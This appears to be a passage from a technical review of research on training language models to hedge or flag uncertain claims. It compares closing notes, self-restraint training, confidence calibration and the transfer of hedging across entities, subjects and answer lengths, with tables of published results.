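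### Naming the claims in a closing note

UNITref leaves the human-written answer intact and adds a section headed "reflection". If one to ten claims are uncertain, the section lists them. If none are, it expresses confidence in the whole answer, and if more than ten are, it expresses doubt about most of it. The last rule works badly for long answers. LIMA's answers average 44 claims, so if a quarter are uncertain, the average answer has 11, and its reflection would express doubt about most of the answer even though three-quarters of the claims aren't uncertain.

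Averaged across all the training mixtures, adding the note made no statistically significant difference to the truthfulness or informativeness of the answer above it. The design should produce this result, but some individual changes were large, such as Qwen's loss of 11.5 points of informativeness in the table.

Wu and colleagues measure the note's accuracy with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of uncertain claims that the note lists and the share of certain claims that it leaves out. Listing claims at random gives 50%. They calculate it once using CCP to classify claims as uncertain or certain, and again with false claims in place of uncertain ones. They also calculate how well CCP itself could pick out false claims with the best threshold for the test data. These are the results after training on all of LFRQA.

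| Model and test set | Note matches CCP | Note picks out false claims | CCP with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 69.0% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama, WildHallu | 71.4% | 51.2% | 61.4% |
| Qwen, biographies | 71.4% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen, WildHallu | 72.1% | 52.8% | 62.3% |

The models learned a good deal about which of their claims would have a high CCP score, even though they write the note without calculating it. But the note helps readers find errors only slightly. A balanced accuracy of 54% could mean that the note lists 30% of the false claims and 22% of the true ones. In a biography with ten claims of each kind, it would then list about five claims, three of them false. Of the claims it left out, 47% would still be false, compared with 50% in the whole biography.

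Wu and colleagues consider the notes reasonably good given the limits of CCP. That seems generous, because the notes in the table achieve only 10% to 33% of the improvement over chance that CCP could provide. The researchers also assign the ordinary models a score of 50% and don't measure it by asking those models for a closing note. UNITref's models receive an instruction to list doubtful claims, so some of their small advantage could come from the prompt. (The appendix swaps true and false claims in the formula for the third column, which would turn any score above 50% into worse than chance. The description in the main text makes a slip more likely.)

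### Searching for an answer the model can support

UNITcut chooses among claims in an answer somebody else wrote. In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024) have the model search for a better answer of its own or decline to answer. The search uses no outside source, and the training data come from the answers that score best in the model's own evaluation.

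The researchers first define what makes one answer better than another. Accuracy alone won't do, because one true claim scores as well as a thousand. Their utility function counts both kinds of claim:

U = true claims − λ × false claims, with λ = ρ / (1 − ρ).

Here ρ is the lowest accuracy at which answering is worthwhile, and declining scores 0. With ρ = 0.5, λ is 1, so an answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 6. With ρ = 0.8, λ is 4, and the same answer scores 0, the same as declining.

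For each question, the model writes 16 answers and splits them into claims. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well each claim agrees with sentences drawn from its answers. This is close to sample agreement, except that the model judges the agreement itself. Claims rated above ρ go into a new prompt, and the model writes another 16 answers based on them. After three rounds, the researchers add a refusal and rank everything by expected utility. The later answers are not independent evidence because they share the claims in the prompt, so an error kept in the first round can affect all of them.

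Piché and colleagues trained on the results in three ways. SFT used the best answer, DPO used pairs of the best and worst answers, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning, used the utility of every answer. The biography tests covered 800 people from Wikipedia, many of them very obscure. Answers were up to four sentences long, and a larger model, Llama 2 70B, checked their claims against Wikipedia.

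The table's counts of true and false claims are calculated from the published totals and utilities, with ρ = 0.5. They are averages over all questions, and a refusal counts as zero true and zero false claims.

| Model and version | Declined | Accuracy | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 1% | 45% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama, told to decline if unsure | 11% | 48% | 5.8 | 6.1 |
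| Llama, SFT | 73% | 90% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama, DPO | 52% | 86% | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama, RLOO | 50% | 91% | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama, search for accuracy alone, RLOO | 85% | 91% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 1% | 31% | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Mistral, SFT | 82% | 85% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Mistral, DPO | 73% | 83% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Mistral, RLOO | 71% | 84% | 2.9 | 0.4 |

Two of the Llama models are 91% accurate, but one gives four times as many true claims as the other. The one that gives fewer learned from a single round of 48 samples ranked by average accuracy, so the difference comes from the search as well as the scoring.

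Llama with RLOO states slightly more true claims than the original model, although it declines half the questions. Some of this gain may come from vagueness, since the utility function removes the incentive to make few claims but leaves an incentive to make vague ones. Llama 2 70B rated the trained models' answers as less detailed than the original models' answers, especially after DPO and RLOO. On the history test, for example, Mistral originally dated the Battle of Delaware Bay to 1652. After DPO, it wrote only that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War.

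The same incentive may explain what happened with invented historical events, which a model should always decline to describe. The Llama model trained with SFT always declined, but the versions trained with DPO and RLOO seldom did. Piché and colleagues suspect that these versions had learned to write less detailed claims when unsure. When they did answer, most of the trained models made about as many claims about obscure subjects as about famous ones. They had learned more about when to decline than about which claims to leave out.

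### One weak claim treated three ways

Suppose a model's answer about Marant contains one weak claim, her employer:

> Ilse Marant was a bridge engineer, born in Ghent. She worked for the Corvin Bridge Company.

With the weak claim removed, the target is:

> Ilse Marant was a bridge engineer, born in Ghent.

With a hedge in place:

> Ilse Marant was a bridge engineer, born in Ghent. She possibly worked for the Corvin Bridge Company.

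With a closing note:

> Ilse Marant was a bridge engineer, born in Ghent. She worked for the Corvin Bridge Company.
>
> I am not sure about: 1. She worked for the Corvin Bridge Company.

| Treatment | What the reader learns | What training teaches the model to write | How an accuracy score can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nothing about the employer or the doubt | Familiar claims, all stated plainly | Weak claims disappear from the count |
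| Hedge in place | A possible employer, with the doubt beside it | The claim and its hedge together | The score covers only unhedged claims |
| List at the end | A possible employer, with the doubt further down | The claim as fact, then a warning | The score treats listed claims as withdrawn |

Removing weak claims gives the shortest answer, but the reader can't tell whether the model left out the employer because it was unsure or because it had no room. The model also doesn't learn to express doubt about the weak claims it still makes. After UNITcut training on all of LFRQA, about 29% of the claims in Llama's biographies were false, and the training hadn't taught the model to mark them. Declining the whole question, as in Piché and colleagues' method, at least lets the reader see that information is missing, but it also withholds anything the model did know about Marant.

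A hedge within a sentence stays with its claim if someone copies the sentence. A list of weak claims at the end is easier to use for checking, which is what Wu and colleagues intend, and it keeps the main text readable. But a reader who stops early or copies only the first paragraph sees those claims without a hedge. The list also lets the model read the complete claim before judging it, whereas a hedge such as "It is likely that" has to come before the claim. Neither UNIT nor the self-restraint study tested how people use the answers.

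All three treatments can raise an accuracy score without changing what the model knows. For example, a biography might contain 15 strong claims, 12 of them true, and five weak claims, three of them true. Its accuracy is 75%. Removing the weak claims raises it to 80%, and so does hedging them if the score ignores hedged claims. If the weak claims are listed in a closing note, accuracy is 75% when the scorer counts them, as Wu and colleagues do, and 80% when it doesn't. Removal deprives the reader of three true facts to avoid two false ones, and the utility function with ρ = 0.5 falls from 10 to 9.

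## Correcting the confidence score before it is put into words

A method needs a score that identifies weak claims before it can remove them, hedge them or list them at the end. Sample agreement gives a high score to any claim the model repeats, even a false one such as that Ilse Marant was born in Ghent. Questions with known answers can show how often repeated claims are false, and a method can use that rate to lower the score before putting it into words.

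### When the samples share a mistake

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They gave nine Qwen and Llama models short questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong answer they drew 15 more samples, and they counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. Errors that comparing samples can't detect therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The exact share depends on how the samples are drawn. Tan and colleagues used a setting that favors likely words more than the model's own probabilities do, so some of these errors would not have appeared in all 15 samples under the sampling used for FUT.

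They then tested ways of telling wrong answers from right ones in four models. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, was higher for the wrong answer in 82% to 92% of pairs when the error was inconsistent. For self-consistent errors, this fell to 36% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. The drop follows largely from the definition, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agree. Other signals still worked to some extent, which is more informative. Asking the model whether its answer was true ranked 53% to 75% of those pairs correctly. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations reached 75% to 86% after training on labeled answers from the same dataset, and 69% to 79% after training on the other dataset.

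The mistakes also differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Researchers can reuse a labeled set of questions for a new model, but they have to measure the correction again.

Changing the prompt won't reliably expose these errors either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes "persistent" errors, which a model repeats however the question is worded, and links them to misconceptions, myths and partial knowledge absorbed in training.

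For long answers the evidence is less direct. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares sample agreement with fact-checker verdicts for every claim in answers from seven models. On biographies by the three smallest models, the share of samples supporting a claim, used as a confidence score, had an ECE of 10 to 14 percentage points. In about 17% of random pairs of one true and one false claim, the false claim had the higher agreement, counting ties as half. Ignoring samples that didn't mention the claim made the score much worse, as the example of the Aldous Medal suggested it would. The ECE rose to between 37 and 42 points and the share of misranked pairs to about 35%.

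The problem may persist in larger models. In the same data, support counting separated true claims from false ones slightly less well for the largest model than for the smallest, by 0.4 to 5.3 points, in all three model families and on all three test sets. One would expect this if the larger models' remaining errors are more often self-consistent.

A more elaborate way of comparing samples probably won't solve this. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that checking whether each sampled answer entails the claim worked as well as or better than more complex claim-level scores.

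### Correcting the model's own verdict

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, start from the model's assessment of its own answer. The model sees a question and its proposed answer, after some worked examples, and has to continue with "True" or "False". The confidence score is

P(true) / [P(true) + P(false)].

If the model gives "True" a probability of 54% and "False" 6%, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. Like CCP, this score requires the model's probabilities but no comparison between samples. It can also be low for an answer the model always gives, whereas sample agreement is always high for such an answer.

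The correction uses isotonic regression. It sorts labeled answers by score and fits the step function that never decreases and comes closest to their right-or-wrong labels. Suppose answers scored at 0.8 are right 62% of the time and an equal number scored at 0.9 are right 58% of the time. A higher score shouldn't mean lower confidence, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both 60%. Chaudhry and colleagues fit this function on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

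A table based on a survey of how people read probability phrases converts the corrected score into words, much as in FUT. A score of 0.87 to 0.99 becomes "almost certain" or "highly likely", and 0.63 to 0.74 becomes "probably" or "I believe". The phrase goes before, after or inside the answer, and the model is then trained on the result with SFT. Training uses four sampled answers per question and caps the number of examples at each confidence level so that the most common levels don't dominate.

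The models were two sizes of Gemini 1.0, each before and after training to follow instructions. Before the models were fine-tuned to hedge, their self-assessment scores were already fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA, more so for the larger model and for the versions without instruction training. The correction brought the scores close to perfect calibration. After fine-tuning, the hedges of all four models were well calibrated on new questions from the same two datasets. The test converts each phrase back into a number using the table from training, so it doesn't measure how people would interpret the hedges.

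Placing the hedge after the answer gave the lowest calibration error, but FUT's hedges were more faithful when placed inside the sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a hedge at the end is easier to learn because it can't affect the choice of answer.

A third dataset, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so it should elicit many confident mistakes. The self-assessment scores were poorly calibrated on it, and the correction didn't improve them enough to make useful training data, so the researchers left the dataset out of fine-tuning. They had only 100 labeled questions for the correction, and more might have helped. But isotonic regression can't separate true answers from false ones if both receive the same scores, however many labels it has.

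### Answers with several claims

The abstract reports good calibration "particularly for single-claim answers". The experiments tested only such answers, so the phrase describes what was tested and does not mean that longer answers did worse. There are still good reasons to expect poorer calibration on longer answers.

First, a single true-or-false verdict doesn't fit an answer that is partly right. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* had the same three small models judge whole biographies, then compared the resulting confidence with the share of true claims. The average gap was about 45 points. Judging each claim separately and averaging the results reduced it to between 16 and 27 points.

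Self-assessment was poorly calibrated on biographies even for individual claims, with an ECE of 29 to 33 points. The researchers tested models other than Gemini and applied no correction, so correcting the scores with a labeled set might remove much of that error. Labeling the claims would require a fact-checker, however, whereas TriviaQA needs only an answer key. Two thousand claims from a hundred biographies also provide less information than two thousand separate questions, because claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together.

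The meaning of "It is likely" is obvious after a one-line answer, but after a paragraph with fifteen claims it could refer to the last claim or to all of them.

Labels may be more useful for combining scores than for correcting a single score. On WildHallu, support counting ranked 82.0% of Llama3-8B's true and false claims correctly, and the model's own ratings from 0 to 10 ranked 79.8% correctly. A weighted combination, tuned on a separate validation set, reached 88.3% and had an ECE of 4.3 points, compared with 11.1 for support counting. The study didn't train a model to hedge from the combined score.

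### Correcting sample agreement

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, apply the same kind of correction to sample agreement. They draw 100 answers to each training question and group those with the same meaning. For multiple-choice questions, this only means extracting the chosen option. If 90 of the 100 samples choose option C, its raw score is 0.90. They then use isotonic regression on 20,000 questions with known answers to replace that score with the observed accuracy of answers with similar scores.

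The corrected score falls into one of five equal ranges, each with its own phrase, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and that phrase follows the answer. The training set keeps the correct answers and at most one wrong answer per question. Because this drops some samples, FUT's proof about unchanged answers doesn't apply. In a test with Instruct-T5, an older and smaller model, adding two wrong answers per question raised the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked above the wrong one from 72% to 75%, but lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%.

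The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B on two multiple-choice datasets. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from psychology to formal logic, and SocialIQA contains questions about everyday social situations. For each model, the table compares prompting for confidence with training. "Ranking" is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer received higher confidence, counting ties as half.

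| Model and dataset | Ranking, prompted | Ranking, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy at high confidence, prompted | Accuracy at high confidence, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 54.8% | 74.3% | 61.3% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama, SocialIQA | 54.5% | 78.4% | 68.5% | 65.3% | 71.2% | 83.3% |
| Ministral, MMLU | 58.7% | 69.3% | 63.7% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 76.6% |
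| Ministral, SocialIQA | 53.9% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 80.0% |

Before training, the stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting accuracy. On SocialIQA, Llama was right 68% of the time at its lowest confidence level and 65% at its highest. After training, accuracy rose with the stated level. Hager and colleagues don't report ECE because phrases such as "high confidence" have no obvious numerical value. Their evidence for calibration comes from charts of accuracy at each level.

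The paper reports no notable loss of overall accuracy, but Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by eight points, which is hard to dismiss. The true size of the drop is uncertain because Llama's accuracy ranged from 51% to 56% across the other comparison methods.

The correction made a large difference in one case. The trained Llama ranked 78.4% of SocialIQA pairs correctly with it and 68.0% without it, even though isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores. The five confidence ranges probably explain the gain. Agreement scores of 0.82 and 1.00, for example, both fall into "very high confidence". If the labeled questions show that these answers are right 55% and 85% of the time, the correction moves the first group down to "medium confidence", and the model can learn to distinguish the two groups.

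The benefit depends on the model and the labeled questions. Instruct-T5 was already well calibrated, and the correction changed nothing. FLAN-T5 had seen the labeled questions during earlier training, and the correction slightly worsened its ranking, from 88.3% to 87.3%. A model tends to look more reliable on questions it has trained on than on new ones, so those questions are a poor basis for deciding how much to lower its confidence.

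All of this concerns answers with a single claim. Hager and colleagues suggest that their method could attach different confidences to different claims in one answer, but leave testing this to future work.

### From "almost certainly" to "probably"

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 claims from biographies, each with a sample agreement of 0.90, and a fact-checker supports 700 of them. The claim that Ilse Marant was born in Ghent also has an agreement of 0.90. Without the correction, the word table of Chaudhry and colleagues gives the target "Ilse Marant was almost certainly born in Ghent". The correction replaces 0.90 with 0.70, and the target becomes "Ilse Marant was probably born in Ghent".

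Each phrase stands for the midpoint of its range, which is 0.93 for "almost certainly" and 0.685 for "probably". The calibration gap is the distance between that midpoint and 0.70, the share of claims that are true. Faithfulness is 1 minus the distance between the midpoint and the agreement of 0.90.

| Wording | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 0.93 | 23 points | 0.97 |
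| "Probably" | 0.685 | 1.5 points | 0.785 |

The correction removes nearly all of the calibration gap but makes all 1,000 sentences less faithful. When agreement and accuracy differ, no wording can be both calibrated and faithful.

All 1,000 claims also receive the same hedge, "probably", so the reader can tell that about three in ten are false but not which ones. Separating Marant's false birthplace from the 700 true claims would require a second signal, such as the model's own ratings.

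The correction can do harm if the labeled claims are unlike those the model later makes. If claims with 90% agreement are true 95% of the time on another subject, "almost certainly" would be off by 2 points and "probably" by 26.5. Llama3-8B's ratings of its own claims had an ECE of 3.5 points on LongFact and 26.8 on biographies, so a correction fitted to the biographies would probably have made the LongFact ratings worse.

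### Aiming at truth or at sample agreement

Most readers want to know where Marant was born, and they care how often the model repeats an answer only as evidence of that. Someone who prints a birthplace only when it is at least 80% likely to be right would print Ghent after reading "almost certainly" but check it after reading "probably". The corrected hedge is better for that reader, even though it misreports the model's consistency. The case for correction is also stronger if larger models keep making self-consistent errors but make fewer of the others, because hedges faithful to the model's consistency would then fail to flag a growing share of mistakes.

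Labels can do more than lower a whole group of scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sample 50 responses to each question and give each response the target

λ × (share of the 50 that are correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this response is correct, otherwise 0),

with λ set to 0.5. If 40% of the responses are correct, a correct one gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. These average 0.4, and the researchers prove that a model unable to tell its right responses from its wrong ones would still do best to state the question's true success rate. When all 50 responses give the same wrong answer, sample agreement is 1 but the target is 0. As with a fact-checker's verdicts, the model can learn such a target only if some trace sets the error apart.

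Wang and colleagues use these targets to prepare models for reinforcement learning on mathematics. This preparation improved calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks for five reinforcement learning methods. However, a program can verify the answers to these questions, which is true of few claims in a biography.

The main practical argument for using sample agreement as the target is that it needs no labels, so it works on subjects with no reliable source. The resulting score describes this model on this question and doesn't rely on an accuracy rate from other questions, which may differ from it. Anyone with access to the model can also test the hedge by asking the question again.

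In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) pursue this aim with a smoother measure than a count of matching answers. They draw 20 responses and score each pair for similarity, lowering the score when the final answers differ. The target is an entropy that runs from 0 when all the responses are alike to 1 when they have nothing in common. Training then changes only the probability of the words that state the uncertainty, favoring values close to the target.

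The calibration errors in the results table seem to measure distance from the training target rather than from the truth. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested fell from 0.551 with prompting to 0.031 after training. One trained version always stated zero uncertainty. Against right-or-wrong labels, its ECE and its Brier score, the average squared gap, would both equal its error rate, but the published values are 0.178 and 0.083. The figures are therefore better evidence of faithfulness than of calibration to the truth. Accuracy among the more confident answers is a fairer test of usefulness to a reader. On TriviaQA it reached 65%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, so a target made without labels can still carry information about truth.

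The target uncertainty is not a probability. Suppose 10 of 20 responses name Ghent and 10 name Bruges, and the similarity measure treats the responses as otherwise identical. With the published settings, the target uncertainty is only 0.11, while counting answers gives 0.50. Reading 0.11 as the chance of error would be badly misleading. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "stable but wrong", and they present their method as a complement to checks against outside sources.

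The choice also depends on whether the hedge describes the subject or the model's own consistency. "She was almost certainly born in Ghent" is a statement about Marant, and readers will judge it by where she was born. "I give Ghent nearly every time I am asked" describes the model's consistency and remains accurate even if Ghent is wrong. Methods that aim at sample agreement mostly train the model to write the first kind of sentence, which can lead readers to mistake consistency for truth. Correcting the score is the better way to make such sentences reliable when there is a labeled set that resembles the intended use. Otherwise, the second kind of wording would at least avoid overstating what the samples can support.

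## Do the hedges carry over to new entities, subjects and answer lengths?

A corrected confidence score is dependable only for claims like the ones used to fit it. Trained hedging may have the same limit, because a model learns it from a fixed set of questions and then has to answer whatever users ask. Suppose a model has learned to hedge in paragraph-long biographies of engineers. Later requests can differ from its training in four ways:

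- new entities, such as an engineer who was not in the training set
- new subject matter, such as a disease or a company
- a new writing task, such as answering a question instead of writing a biography
- a new answer length, such as one sentence or ten pages.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the rule "hedge the birth dates of obscure people" would work for new engineers but be useless for diseases. The table shows what changed in each of the main transfer tests. "Mostly" means that the test questions come from a different source than the training data, but some may be about people or works that also appear in it.

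| Trained on | Tested on | New entities | New subject | New task | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia paragraphs (Band and colleagues) | Other trivia questions | Mostly | No | No | No |
| | Science and biomedical questions | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| | 500 biographies | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Three long-answer collections (*LoGU*) | The same collections | Unclear | No | No | No |
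| | ASQA, ambiguous questions | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Shorter |
| PopQA sentences (Eikema and colleagues) | Other PopQA questions | Partly | No | No | No |
| | Natural Questions, TriviaQA | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Short trivia answers (*UNCLE*) | Paragraphs on five kinds of entity | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Much longer |
| Long answers (*UNCLE*) | Short answers on the same entities | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Much shorter |

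### Whether the test entities were new

The simplest test would train on one set of people and test on another, changing nothing else. None of these studies clearly did that.

Eikema and colleagues kept six kinds of PopQA question, about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors, birthplaces and occupations, and split the individual questions at random between training and testing. The same film can therefore appear in a training question about its director and a test question about its screenwriter. The training question doesn't reveal the right hedge for the test question, but it may teach the model that it has little information about the film.

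The problem could be larger for *LoGU*. It lists the same three collections as sources for its training data and its main tests, and doesn't mention holding out any entities. The biography test set covers 500 people, and Mistral's SFT set has 7,970 biography examples, or about 16 per person if they all come from those 500. If so, the model would have trained on fact-checked answers to its own test questions, and memory would explain part of the 27-point rise in FA on biographies.

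### From trivia to science and biographies

Band and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA and then tested on three other question sets. Jeopardy, from the television quiz, is close to the training data. SciQ has physics, chemistry and biology exam questions, and BioASQ has questions written by biomedical experts. The model still writes a paragraph on the topic, so the subject changes but the task and length don't.

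The trained model's ECE is 0.108 on TriviaQA and two to three times that, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3, on the science and biomedical questions. If the error is all overconfidence, claims stated with 80% confidence would be right only 50% to 60% of the time. Without hedging training, the same Llama model had an ECE of 0.257 on trivia when given eight examples in its prompt.

The hedging model still beats the factuality-trained models on all of these sets, but this is a weak test of transfer because those models never hedge. The human readers judged only TriviaQA paragraphs, and Claude simulated the reader for the other sets.

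The biographies are a larger change because scoring covers every claim instead of one answer. Claude split the 500 biographies into claims, removed subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia passages. It also turned each hedge into a number, guided by a short list of phrases and the probabilities people gave them in an earlier study. Both stages of the hedging model had lower ECE and higher accuracy than the factuality-trained models, and the second stage improved on the first.

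This is better evidence that the hedging generalizes. The reward stage scored only the one claim in each paragraph that answered a trivia question, yet it also improved the hedges on claims throughout a biography. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the higher accuracy comes from vaguer claims.

In the paper's sample biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model gives a 75% chance that he was chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and a 50% chance that he designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus. It hedges between Ireland and Scotland as his birthplace, though Byrne is South African. The only claim it marks as "certain" is that he had a profound impact on Formula One cars.

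### Ambiguous questions

*LoGU* uses ASQA as a test outside the training collections. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, so a good answer has to cover several readings. The table also shows the number of correct claims per answer and how much of the gap between random hedging and a perfect UA each model closes, both calculated the same way as for the training collections.

| Model and method | FA | UA | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Gap closed |
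|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 71.3 | – | 4.0 | 9.9 | – |
| Mistral, prompted | 73.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 45% |
| Mistral, SFT | 79.9 | 63.2 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 84.3 | 68.9 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 56% |
| Llama, original | 77.9 | – | 3.9 | 13.7 | – |
| Llama, prompted | 79.3 | 51.7 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Llama, SFT | 82.4 | 48.8 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 34% |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 87.3 | 55.2 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 42% |

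The trained models place their hedges at least as well here as on the collections they were trained on, where Mistral closed 47% to 50% of the gap and Llama 37% to 44%. Memorized test entities therefore can't explain the whole effect. Llama also halves its wrong claims here without losing correct ones, whereas it lost more than 40% of its correct claims in biographies and on LongFact.

However, prompting alone places hedges nearly as well as training does. Telling Mistral to express doubt closed only 19% of the gap on LongFact but 45% on ASQA, so much of the skill on ASQA was available before training. The clearer benefit of training is that the model keeps its correct claims, while the prompted versions state only half as many.

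ASQA is also a fairly mild change from the training collections. The original models are right about 71% and 78% of the time on it, within their range on those collections. Its answers have 14 to 18 claims, making them shorter than most of the training answers but still long enough for the model to leave things out.

### From PopQA to other short questions

FUT, which matches hedge words to contradictions among samples, was tested with the smallest change from its training data. Eikema and colleagues call Natural Questions and TriviaQA "not strictly out-of-domain", though they note large differences in style and difficulty. About 84% of the PopQA test questions have a person's name as the answer, while answers in the other two sets are more varied. All three sets call for one-sentence answers. These are the results for OLMo2 13B.

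| Measure | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original model | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Faithfulness (cMFG), original with hedging prompt | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Faithfulness, FUT with interwoven hedges | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness, FUT with appended hedges | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Faithfulness, numerical version | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Faithfulness barely changes, even though the original model is nearly three times as accurate on TriviaQA as on PopQA. A model that had only learned how often to write "impossible" on PopQA would do badly on the easier sets, where its answers agree more often. But a model that always wrote "possible" would score 0.75 on any of the three. The distribution of scores for individual answers ruled that out on PopQA. Eikema and colleagues don't publish this distribution for the other two sets, so the scores of 0.76 and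 0.77 there could in principle come from much less selective hedging.

The replication by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues is a harder test because its ten datasets include mathematics and exam questions. FUT's averages there were 0.66 and 0.67. These scores cannot be compared directly with those in the table because the models and measure differ, but they suggest that FUT's hedges fit less well on tasks unlike trivia.

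### Asking for the same facts in one line and in a paragraph

None of these tests changes the answer length much. *UNCLE*, a 2025 benchmark by largely the same group as *LoGU*, varies it directly. Its 1,066 entities are people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of statements such as "*V for Vendetta*, production designer, Owen Paterson".

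The researchers kept the kinds of fact that Wikidata most often records for each kind of entity, except unsuitable ones such as database identifiers. Each of the 3,932 long questions names the facts to cover, so a model can no longer choose easy things to write about. For example, the question about *V for Vendetta* asks for a paragraph that includes the running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each of these facts also has its own short question, and there are more than 20,000 short questions in all.

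To decide what a model knows, the researchers ask it each short question five times, with random sampling. They count a fact as known if at least one answer is right. The model then answers the short and long questions once each, with an instruction to express doubt where it is unsure. GPT-4o compares the answers with Wikidata and labels each fact correct, incorrect or uncertain. Human annotators checked 100 samples and found that its labels were wrong for 5% of the long answers and 3% of the short ones.

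Three new measures join FA and UA:

- known-to-correct rate (KCR) = known facts stated correctly / all known facts
- unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR) = unknown facts hedged / all unknown facts
- expression accuracy (EA) = (known facts stated correctly + unknown facts hedged) / all facts.

Suppose a question about Ilse Marant asks for ten facts, and the model knows six of them. It states five of those correctly and hedges the sixth. Of the four it doesn't know, it hedges one and gets three wrong. KCR is then 5/6 (83%), UUR is 1/4 (25%), EA is 6/10 (60%), FA is 5/8 (62.5%) and UA is 1/2 (50%).

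In *LoGU*'s tests, the model could have raised its FA to 100% by leaving out the three wrong facts. Here GPT-4o is instructed to mark a requested fact as incorrect if the paragraph omits it, so the model can't raise its score by leaving facts out.

*UNCLE* counts a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once in five tries, which is a generous rule. A model that names the right production designer in only 20% of its answers has a 67% chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵). A faithful model should express strong doubt about this fact, but *UNCLE* will usually score that hedge as a mistake. The researchers suggest adding a middle category of "maybe known" facts in future versions.

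### Models without hedging training

The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. Even when instructed to express doubt, none hedged more than 6% of the facts it didn't know.

| Model | Unknown facts hedged, long | Unknown facts hedged, short | Known facts correct, long | Known facts correct, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 87.9% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
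| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 2.8% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1% | 2.4% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 1.9% | 85.4% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 3.5% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.9% | 5.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 4.1% | 79.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 2.8% | 4.8% | 84.7% | 92.2% |

All ten models got more of their known facts right in short answers than in paragraphs, and eight of them also hedged unknown facts more in short answers. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model hedged a smaller share of its unknown facts in long answers than the smaller one did.

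When the larger open models hedged, they were better than the smaller ones at picking facts they didn't know. Random hedging would get a UA equal to the share of facts a model didn't know, which can be calculated from the published rates. In long answers, the three smaller open models beat that baseline by about 3 to 7 points and the three larger ones by about 10 to 17. The larger models' raw UA is lower only because they have fewer unknown facts to hedge. These differences are rough, since Llama 3 70B hedged only about one fact in 200.

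The short-answer UA figures for the four closed models can't be right as published. GPT-3.5 stated 97.4% of its known facts correctly, so it hedged at most 2.6% of them, but a UA of 2.63% would require it to have hedged about 6%. The paper's discussion of which group hedges more accurately also contradicts its table, so the comparison between open and closed models is best left aside.

### Training on short answers, long answers or both

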